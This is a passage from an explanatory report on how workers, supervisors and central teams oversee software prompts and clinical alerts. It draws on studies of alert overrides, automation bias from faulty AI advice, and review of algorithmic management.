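| Dismissed | 0 | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

In a simple example, two workers each receive 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are warranted. A careful worker dismisses only the 900 unwarranted prompts, while another dismisses 900 at random, so both have an override rate of 90 per cent. Experts reviewing the dismissals would approve all of the careful worker's and about 810, or 90 per cent, of the random worker's. A manager would probably be pleased with a 90 per cent approval rate, even though the worker might not be reading the prompts. The two workers differ most clearly in the share of warranted prompts they followed, which is 100 per cent for the careful worker and about 10 per cent for the random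 one. To calculate that share, reviewers have to judge the prompts as well as the dismissals.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged whether each alert and the physician's response to it were appropriate.

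| | Alert warranted | Alert unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the alert | 13 | 8 |
| Doctor overrode the alert | 15 | 340 |
| Reviewers couldn't judge the response | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 354 |

The doctors overrode 355 alerts (93 per cent), and 340 of those overrides (96 per cent) were justified. They were clearly using judgement, since they followed 13 of the 28 warranted alerts and would have followed only about two if they had picked the same number of alerts at random. But they still overrode more than half of the warranted alerts. A hospital could make its alert system look excellent or alarming by choosing which of these findings to publish.

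The study also casts doubt on override logs. The researchers deliberately picked 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as followed. They found from the records that many doctors had cancelled the order after the alert, then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 "followed" alerts were really overrides. Alerts logged as followed were about as likely to be warranted as those logged as overridden (7.7 against 7 per cent), which made it look as if doctors were choosing at random which alerts to follow.

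These percentages don't describe the whole hospital, because the researchers sampled only from the 20 medication alerts that doctors overrode often. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were warranted, and less about which responses were right. Still, an employer could easily make the same mistake with its own log. For example, a call-centre agent who slows down for ten seconds until the box disappears, then speeds up again, would probably count as having followed the prompt.

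### Evidence for alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but researchers rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors. Only one review gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

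Ray and colleagues point out that a tired reader would be expected to dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. The prescribers in Nanji's study overrode 29 per cent of duplicate-drug alerts but 78 per cent of kidney alerts, so they may have been reading the alerts and underestimating some of the dangers. Sending fewer interaction alerts might help a doctor who has stopped reading them, but a doctor who reads them and thinks they are trivial needs a clearer statement of how severe the interaction is. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes, but they haven't yet tested this measure.

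*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British hospital nurses. Those who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and had higher override rates than those who got fewer than 10. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but the nurses rated their own vigilance, and a hard shift could cause both more alerts and more tiredness.

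Some alerts keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 37 per cent of them. The override rate was 40 per cent in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign of the steady rise that alert fatigue should cause. Prescribers overrode 4 per cent of the alerts in emergency care and 52 per cent in family and internal medicine.

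Patients' histories seem to explain many of the overrides. When a patient had an earlier prescription for this kind of painkiller, prescribers overrode 60 per cent of the alerts. For all other patients, the figure works out at 4 per cent. Many prescribers may have reasoned that the patient had already taken the drug without harm. Their overrides don't look like inattention, though they may not have been good medical decisions.

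Whether workers comply also depends heavily on how forceful the alert is. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 per cent, and the lowest level stopped 517 out of 52,146, or 1 per cent. The hospital used the lowest level for some problems that the researchers consider low-risk, so prescribers may have been right to carry on, but they may also have stopped reading these alerts.

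### Experiments with wrong advice

Workers can also make the opposite mistake and follow a wrong prompt. A log doesn't show this mistake because it records the response as a success. Researchers study it by deliberately giving people faulty advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).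 About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the tool, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

This trial compared people given bad advice with people given good advice. The good advice presumably raised scores above what people would have managed alone, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect the other group's lack of help rather than harm from bad advice. To separate the two, researchers have to know what each person would have answered without advice.

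In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 of these decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the assistant had the wrong one. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the assistant, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may simply have found the sources more convincing. A workplace prompt that gives a reason, such as "Slow down: the customer has asked the same question twice",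 is more useful than "slow down" when it is right. If the effect is real, workers will probably also find such a prompt harder to dismiss when it is wrong.

Testing people with deliberate software errors can make them look more gullible than they would be at work, because real software tends to make mistakes on cases that people also find difficult. In the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists' diagnoses matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those cases, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the software. Only the other 12 were changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

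An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave a much worse result with invented errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also found that beginners were more vulnerable. Wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Employers often aim coaching prompts at new staff, who are least able to tell when a prompt is wrong.

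Workers who get prompts during a call or a shift are usually short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on medical experts who were estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support (about 7 per cent), the experts replaced a correct judgement with the software's wrong one. In 29, they replaced a wrong judgement with the software's correct one. The harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates were further off. The numbers were too small to support more than a description of the results.

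*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a call-centre prompt. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, software listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the software and 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations with the software took about 11 per cent longer.

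The software also ran invisibly in the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could see how often doctors reached its wrong diagnoses by themselves. Doctors did so 38.8 per cent of the time when they couldn't see the suggestion and 55.8 per cent when they could. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and with only 13 doctors the study could easily have missed a real effect or exaggerated one. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

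### What makes people less likely to follow bad advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help doctors decide when to doubt ChatGPT's recommendations. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

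The gain is worthwhile, but the interval is wide, and the trial can't show which of the two measures worked. The traffic light is also one more prompt. It helps only if the other models detect the first model's errors, and a green light on a wrong recommendation might make matters worse.

A simpler method is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, the dermatologists all wrote down their own answers first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. The method also suits some prompts better than others, since a driver can't record his view of the following distance before hearing a warning about it.

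Explanations can increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove that harm. For prompts, this favours explanations that the worker can check at a glance. A nurse can easily compare "No blood level since 08:00" with what she knows, but she can't do that with "high risk: 0.83".

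All these experiments tested clinicians or clinical students judging someone else's condition. Supervisors who review other people's cases can make similar mistakes. But none of the trials penalized participants for rejecting the advice, and some employers do penalize workers for this.

### When refusing a prompt costs the worker something

In 2019 an Amazon delivery driver used an employee chat to post a route that had no way in or out. He asked whether to ignore the instructions and deliver the parcel, which would automatically put a citation on his file for breaking the route, or drive in circles for five hours and never deliver it. Over the following week, other drivers posted nearly a hundred similar problems in the thread. The sociologist Diana Enriquez describes the exchange in *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (2026).

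The driver had noticed the error, knew how to correct it and had time to do so, but he didn't have permission to deviate from the route. The software recorded the deviation and the citation was automatic, regardless of what he knew about the road. He had a place to complain, but the people reading were other drivers, who couldn't change the route. A thread of complaints can't show how often this happened or how many citations managers later withdrew, but it does show how a penalty can undermine a worker's check on the software even when he has caught the error and knows how to correct it.

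Penalties also make it harder for the employer to find the fault. The log records drivers who follow a bad route as compliant, and perhaps slow, and those who leave it as guilty of misconduct, so the employer can't tell from either record that the map is wrong.

Workers who can't refuse openly often find workarounds. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon warehouses, interviewing 16 workers and following workers' online communities. They describe gaps between the work the tracking system recorded and the work people actually did, and what workers called "tricks" for dealing with the system. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how widespread the tricks are. A trick helps one worker get through a shift, but nobody who could correct the system learns of the fault, so it remains for the next worker.

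Enriquez found something similar in offices when she interviewed 50 middle managers. She describes managers who, under pressure to show that AI was working, claimed that an AI tool had produced clean drafts they had written themselves. An employer who counted those drafts as successes would have overestimated how well the tool worked.

As a remedy, Enriquez proposes an override that workers can use without penalty. Employers may reasonably worry that some drivers would use it to take detours for their own convenience. They could check a sample of overrides afterwards and issue a citation only when the driver had no good reason. Whether or not the law protects a worker who refuses a prompt, a driver with parcels to deliver is unlikely to rely on it.

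### Reasons and feedback buttons

Many hospital systems ask doctors why they are overriding an alert, but the answers are often of little use. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", gave limited insight into alert fatigue. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors also chose "other" and left the text field empty.

A doctor can close the alert by choosing "will monitor", but that doesn't show whether the doctor thought the warning was wrong, thought it was right but the risk was acceptable, or just wanted it to go away. A hospital could find out a little more by checking whether the doctor then ordered the relevant test. Other reasons on Poly's list are much more helpful because they identify something to fix. Doctors reported that the allergy information was inaccurate, that the medication list was out of date, that the patient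 wasn't pregnant, or that the system had misread the prescription. A menu would be more useful if it offered reasons like these instead of mainly collecting excuses.

If an employer asks for a reason every time, an agent who dismisses 90 prompts a day and takes ten seconds to give each reason loses 15 minutes a day. She will also soon learn which answer is quickest to click. The employer could instead ask for a reason after one dismissal in ten, chosen at random. That would take the agent a minute and a half a day and still give a fair picture of why people dismiss prompts. Some hospitals have tried requiring a justification only for severe alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes this as feasible, based on single-site studies.

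One good report from a voluntary fault-reporting button can be enough to expose a broken rule. The number of clicks is a poor measure of how many prompts are wrong, because annoyed or conscientious workers will click more than others. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faults that the people who got the alerts were well placed to spot. One alert, meant to make staff check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital, fired by accident when an outpatient provider opened the record. Another warned nurses about suicide risk because of an old entry such as depression on the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for admission, and gave them no action to take.

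When the nurse clicks "This prompt was wrong", whoever reads the report also needs to know which rule fired, on what data and at what time. The software can attach these details automatically, so the nurse only has to add "blood taken at one, result not in yet". Someone with the power to change the rule then has to read the report, which is the job of the central programmes that repair or retire bad alerts. It also helps to tell the nurse what happened, because she has good reason to stop reporting a fault if she has reported it four times and heard nothing.

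The employer also has to keep reports out of the worker's score. Otherwise, an agent who may dismiss only a limited number of prompts will be penalized for each fault she reports.

Even a well-run button for reporting problems usually sits on the prompt itself, so workers can't use it when the prompt fails to appear. A nurse who happens to notice that a reminder has stopped appearing needs a way to report it that is always available, such as a permanent link in the patient's record.

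## Supervisors who review prompts and correct the system

At the end of a shift, a call-centre supervisor opens a dashboard showing each agent's call times, customer ratings and share of prompts followed. One agent followed 40 per cent of his pace prompts, while most of the team followed more than 80. She opens a few of the prompts he dismissed and plays the recordings. In one call, the customer was about to board a plane and asked him to be quick. In another, he rushed through the cancellation terms for no obvious reason, and the customer rang back an hour later to ask what they meant.

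The two dismissals look the same on the dashboard. After listening to the calls, the supervisor can mark the first prompt as wrong, so that it no longer counts against the agent, and talk to him about the second call. Both calls are over by then, so she cannot help either customer.

She also hasn't changed the rule. If the threshold stays at 170 words a minute, the next customer in a hurry will set off the same prompt, and she will have to correct the record again. Some employers may let a supervisor adjust the threshold for her own team. If hers doesn't, she has to ask the central team, and she may not know whom to ask or ever hear what they decided.

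### How much a supervisor can review

A supervisor whose 20 workers each get 60 prompts a shift would need ten hours to review all 1,200, even at an optimistic 30 seconds each. In practice, she has to review a sample or wait for complaints.

A supervisor of 20 workers who spends half an hour a day on review can check 60 prompts, or three per worker. That adds up to 300 in a five-day week. If she picks them at random, she can estimate the share of wrong prompts across the team to within about six percentage points.

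She will know much less about each worker, because she has seen only 15 of each person's prompts. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 per cent of one agent's prompts and 30 per cent of another's, perhaps because of an accent. In a weekly sample of 15, the first agent will have three or more wrong prompts in almost one week in five, and the second will have two or fewer in about one week in eight, so the supervisor could easily confuse the two. After four weeks she would expect about six wrong prompts for the first agent and 18 for the second, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

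A supervisor with a ranked list of agents will probably start at the bottom, rather than pick at random, and review the prompts that the lowest-ranked agent dismissed. This can clear an agent whom the software has treated unfairly, but it won't find the wrong prompts that other agents followed, because those agents have good scores and nobody has a reason to review their records.

Complaints are a better guide to errors, because the worker has already noticed that something is wrong and can explain what information the software lacked. They also take longer to review. If agents contest 2 per cent of the 1,200 prompts, the supervisor gets 24 cases a day, which take two hours at five minutes each. She will be tempted to accept or reject them all without considering each one. New or temporary staff may not complain at all.

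Good evidence makes an appeal much quicker. Suppose a lorry's camera flags the driver for following too closely, and his supervisor receives a video clip. If the clip shows a car cutting in ahead of him, she can cancel the alert in under a minute without relying on his word. But if the clip starts two seconds later, it shows only a lorry too close to a car, and he looks careless. Whoever decides how much footage to keep from before an alert therefore affects which appeals can succeed.

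### How call-centre workers see these reviews

The most direct evidence on such reviews comes from a British study that its researchers describe in Social Europe. They surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025, and they interviewed union representatives across eight call centres in telecommunications and finance. The study mainly covers software that scores calls rather than prompts that appear during them. But a wrong score causes an agent much the same trouble as a wrongly logged override, and both need a manager to correct them.

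Constant voice recording applied to 81.3 per cent of the agents surveyed. This typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software estimates how speakers feel from their conversation. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls and form their own view of an agent. Now the software scores every call, and supervisors receive scores for hundreds of calls they haven't heard.

According to the union representatives, these scores can affect the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Developers and managers typically told staff that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives suspected that it also assessed tone and might penalise some accents or neurodivergent staff.

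An agent who suspects that her scores are wrong has no way to find out if she can't see the criteria. Her manager may not be able to find out either, because many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the software worked. Managers also raised this difficulty in the OECD's employer survey.

In some of the call centres, employees could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score. In others, they found it hard to get a review. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it.

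This is evidence that review makes the system seem fairer, but it doesn't show whether review reduces errors. A manager who reverses one score in fifty might make her staff feel heard while most of the wrong scores stand. Employers that allow appeals may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could make the system seem fairer. The interviewees were union representatives, who probably hear more from members with grievances than from those without.

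Researchers could test whether appeals remove errors by having people score a random sample of calls without seeing the software's result, then comparing how many wrong scores remain on record at call centres with and without appeals. Appeals over scores cannot fix the representatives' other main complaint, that employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software.

### Warehouse managers who correct or work around the data

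Amazon measures its warehouse workers unusually closely, but managers still decide what many of the measurements mean. When a worker's scanner is idle for too long, the software records "time off task". The US workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed said they had to explain gaps of more than three to five minutes. The manager might accept the explanation and clear the record, or reject it and give a warning. One worker said more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal, so a manager's view of a faulty record could decide whether someone kept their job.

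Having a good explanation, such as a scanner that logged her out, doesn't always help a worker. One interviewee said that managers sometimes believed him and sometimes told him it was his fault even when it wasn't. The system wrongly recorded another worker as being on a break for an hour, and she considered herself lucky to have a decent relationship with management. A new worker, or one the manager disliked, might have received a warning for the same error.

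Managers can also change records for their own benefit. One worker said managers edited the hours in the system to make their own productivity figures look better. None of the 16 interviewees was a manager, so their claims about managers' motives are second-hand.

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* reports on interviews with 26 middle managers at Amazon's warehouses in Poland, 14 held in 2018 and 2019 and 12 between 2023 and 2025. One manager described discrediting a report on a worker's behalf when, for example, the worker's computer had broken. Another asked slow workers whether something had gone wrong and avoided quoting their numbers at them. A third assigned jobs according to ability, because an older worker might struggle to read the small type on a scanner but could load packages well.

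These managers kept some discretion, but using it could cause them problems. One took the employees' side "a bit too often" and lost the support of the human resources department. Another said the extra work and explaining could not be sustained in the long run. An employer that wants managers to correct the software therefore has to give them time to do it and protect them when they do.

Managers also hid some of their corrections. One put the error rate of the company's forecasts at 40 or 50 per cent and said that the team made up the difference with leave and overtime, without higher managers knowing. Another was reprimanded for supposedly making the site look bad by asking questions at the end of a meeting. The warehouse keeps running, but the people who could repair the forecasts have no reason to think anything is wrong. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* argues that this quiet resistance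 helps stabilise the system the managers object to.

The error rate is one manager's estimate, and it concerns plans for the whole warehouse, not prompts to workers. The researchers found their interviewees through informal networks, which may have led them to people with more complaints than usual, although they also looked for managers who didn't fit that pattern. Managers may also recall being more lenient than their workers remember, so it helps to interview both groups. *Lost in Automation?* (2025) did this in Spain, with 51 interviews of managers and shop-floor workers at three dark stores, which are small warehouses that fill online orders and have no shoppers.

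Amazon is an extreme case, and supervisors elsewhere may well have more freedom. *Between control and participation* (2024), a case study in logistics, concludes that conventional companies, unlike platforms, can automate management decisions only within narrow limits. It separates three phases: setting the goals, producing the data and using the data. Most of the corrections that Amazon's workers and managers describe belong to the last phase. For example, a manager can excuse a gap in a worker's scans, but someone else decided that such gaps should count against workers.

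### A call centre that replaced its supervisors with software

On 18 September 2019, a large service company began moving agents in its outbound call centre from human supervisors to an "algorithmic supervisor" that gave them real-time feedback. In *Algorithmic Supervisor and Employee Performance*, Gu, Li and Zhang (2025) compared 220,085 calls from the three months before the change and the three months after.

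Agents served 15.8 per cent fewer customers after the change, but the number of satisfied customers rose by 14.9 per cent. If the agents had previously served 100 customers and satisfied 50 of them, they would now serve about 84 and satisfy about 57, raising the share of satisfied customers from 50 to 68 per cent.

The change also affected men and women differently. Men had performed better than women under human supervisors, but after the change women improved relative to men by 11.5 per cent in customers served and 14 per cent in satisfied customers. The software's feedback may have suited the women better, or the human supervisors may have given women less useful help than they gave men.

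The results are encouraging for real-time prompts, but a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of cause. The first three months fell mostly in summer and the last three mostly in autumn, and the company's customers, products or staff could have changed in between. A comparison with similar agents who kept their human supervisors throughout would show how much of the difference the software caused. Three months is also a short time to see whether agents tire of the feedback.

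Most importantly, Gu and colleagues measured customer service, not oversight. Customer satisfaction could have risen even if the software gave thousands of wrong prompts that nobody caught. The study compared human coaches with software, but it did not test whether the software would do even better with a supervisor checking it.

### Experiments with people who review a system's decisions

In *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight*, Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr (2025) designed an experiment to compare human management, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management overseen by a person. They report that adding human oversight to algorithmic management can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. They call these findings preliminary, and the study concerns digital labour platforms, so it would be premature to rely on them for a call centre or a hospital.

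A much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave a less hopeful result. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

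About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "fair" model that used neither. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a reviewer could see that a woman had lost marks because of her gender.

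The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet the generic model changed whom they favoured. Professionals who chose without a model favoured women, while those who used the generic model favoured men. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

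People can reject much of a model's advice and still absorb its bias. If a model changes only five choices in every hundred, but always in favour of men, it still changes the overall result. A supervisor who often disagrees with the software may therefore still be influenced by it. Most of the professionals also earned less by using their own judgement than they would have by following either model every time.

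Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants and found that these participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Likewise, a supervisor who clears an agent's record may not have been told what counts as a good reason to dismiss a prompt, and she rarely finds out whether she judged a case correctly.

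EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises the study and warns that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

An employer could do this for supervisors by logging their corrections as well as the workers' overrides. If the log showed that a supervisor granted 70 per cent of appeals from the day shift but 30 per cent from the night shift, somebody should check whether the night shift had weaker cases. Without the log, the employer wouldn't notice if workers had to be on good terms with the manager to get a record corrected, as some of the Amazon workers believed.

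The professionals in the experiment chose between strangers on a screen in a single session, whereas a supervisor knows her workers and has to face them the next day. This gives her more context for judging an excuse and more reason to be generous, but also more opportunity for favouritism, so we can't infer from the experiment how biased her corrections would be.

### Can oversight make a faulty system look acceptable?

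Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. These policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from experimental evidence that people mostly can't do so reliably. The requirement therefore does little to protect the public but reassures them that somebody is in control, which lets agencies adopt faulty systems they would otherwise struggle to defend. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker who failed to correct the algorithm gets the blame instead of the people who chose it.

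In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people an online prediction task and found that human involvement increased the uptake of an algorithm's recommendations but made the resulting decisions less accurate. This is only one experiment, and its task was far removed from supervising staff, but it shows that greater acceptance of a system's recommendations can come with less accurate decisions.

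The same could be happening in British call centres. Workers there felt better about the software where a manager could correct it. That is reassuring if managers are removing most of the wrong scores, but if they are removing hardly any, the reviews are making a faulty system easier to accept, as Green fears. We can't tell which is true from workers' feelings, and courts face a similar difficulty when they ask whether a person's intervention was meaningful.

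Green opposes leaving the decisions to software. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification. He is writing about government, which owes the public explanations that a private employer may not, but an employer could easily test its oversight first too. Before relying on supervisors' reviews, it could add 50 prompts it knows to be wrong to the cases they review and count how many they mark as wrong. If they catch only 15, the employer shouldn't tell its staff that a person checks the system.

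A reasonable reply to Green is that reviewers often fail because of their working conditions. A supervisor who has half an hour to review 1,200 prompts and no idea what triggered them will miss most of the errors, but an employer can change all of those conditions. If so, Green's evidence supports improving oversight, and counts against oversight only where employers won't pay to improve it. Researchers who study the design of oversight work have started to test how much reviewers improve under better conditions.

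### Better screens and better jobs for reviewers

In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, the participants who checked every test found the work frustrating. They preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look where it was likely to have given points unjustly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to understand their responsibilities clearly and to compare notes with other reviewers.

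A call-centre supervisor could use the same approaches. She could start with agents who were speaking at 171 or 172 words a minute, where a small error in the transcript would have decided whether the agent got a prompt. That would make better use of her half hour than opening prompts in the order they arrived. But it wouldn't find the customer with a plane to catch, whose agent was speaking at 195 words a minute, so she would still need to review some prompts at random.

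In a longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. As part of their normal jobs, the tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises by chat. Each tutor read at least five of the conversations a week and gave feedback on what the assistant had done badly.

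This is a tiny load compared with 1,200 prompts a shift, yet the tutors disliked how repetitive the work was. They also felt cut off from the students and from each other, and couldn't see whether their feedback made any difference. But they had a good deal of freedom in how they did the work, and found the amount of it mostly tolerable.

The researchers then made six changes to the tutors' screen for the last weeks of the course. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to look at made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community they valued. But they were still unsure whether their feedback mattered, with good reason, since the course team used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that this was a problem with the oversight itself and that no interface could make up for it.

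The study covered only eight tutors at one university, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also examined what the work was like rather than how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it addresses only part of Green's argument. A reviewer who enjoys her work may still miss errors, but a bored reviewer who thinks nobody reads her corrections seems unlikely to stay attentive for years.

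Some attempts to strengthen oversight could easily make this worse, such as requiring supervisors to approve every score before it reaches an agent's record. Faas and colleagues draw on Kevin Baum and Johann Laux's distinction between a person whose approval the process needs to produce a result and a person outside the process who can correct it. Someone who routinely approves every result is only a step in the process and provides no oversight. A supervisor with 1,200 approvals a shift would have little choice but to approve them without checking each one.

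The employer would do better to ask supervisors for fewer reviews and act on more of them. Otherwise, a supervisor who has corrected the same kind of prompt about work pace 40 times will have to keep correcting it, however good her review screen is.

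## Central teams that monitor prompts across the organisation

A supervisor who keeps correcting the same prompt needs somebody who can change the rule behind it. In a large organisation, a central team usually has this job and may look after hundreds of prompts at dozens of sites.

### What a central team does

The team starts by listing the prompts. A useful inventory gives each prompt's purpose, trigger, data, recipients and owner. The owner of the nurse's blood-test reminder, for example, should be a person who can decide whether the hospital still needs it. Listing "IT department" or a doctor who has since left doesn't help much.

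Before a prompt goes live, someone tests it on invented cases. The blood-test reminder should appear for a patient who has had the drug but no test, and should not appear once the result is in. A good tester would also try a patient whose sample is on its way to the laboratory. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, recommend that someone other than the person who built the rule test it, and that existing rules be retested after every change, because an edit meant for one prompt can break another.

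Once the prompt is live, the software should log each appearance, the employee's response, and the version of the rule that was running. Without the version, the team can't tell whether a rise in dismissals began when somebody edited the rule. The team then compares responses across sites, shifts and types of worker. If night nurses dismiss a reminder twice as often as day nurses, the rule may have been written for daytime laboratory hours.

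When a number looks odd, someone has to find out why, usually by talking to the people who receive the prompt. The team can then repair the prompt, show it to fewer people or retire it. If the fault is in the vendor's software, the team depends on the vendor. Wright and colleagues could read the source code of their hospital's own system and interview its developers, but they point out that a hospital with a commercial system may need the vendor's help to do either. An employer is in a better position if its contract gives it the logs, advance notice of changes and a deadline for repairs.

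### Who does the work

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has a panel of more than thirty experts who review its alerts. The panel includes doctors, nurses, pharmacists, operational managers and technical analysts, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, included interviews with two pharmacists and two nurses from the groups that govern alerts there.

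Responsibility is often spread across several bodies. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of US hospitals. Of those that used predictive AI, 74 per cent said more than one body was accountable for evaluating it. The most common was a committee or task force for predictive AI (66 per cent), followed by heads of departments (60 per cent). IT staff came last, at 41 per cent. Several bodies may catch more errors than one, but each may also assume that another is doing the checking.

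In an ordinary firm, some mix of operations managers, IT staff, human resources and the vendor's account manager would probably do the work. A call centre has no obvious counterpart to the hospital pharmacist, who knows the subject of the alert and can tell the IT department that the rule is wrong. Experienced agents and coaches come closest, so a firm that leaves them off the team will have trouble judging whether a prompt makes sense.

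### How a team can spot a reminder that has partly stopped

Suppose a hospital's blood-test reminder normally appears 120 times a day, and then a software change cuts the average to 90. The monitoring team wants an alarm that detects this drop without going off on every quiet day.

If the cases that trigger the reminder arise independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 120, the standard deviation is about 11. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a count falls more than three standard deviations below the mean, which here means below about 87.

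| | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Normal average | 120 | 840 |
| Standard deviation | 11 | 29 |
| Alarm if the count falls below | 87 | 753 |
| Average after the software change | 90 | 630 |

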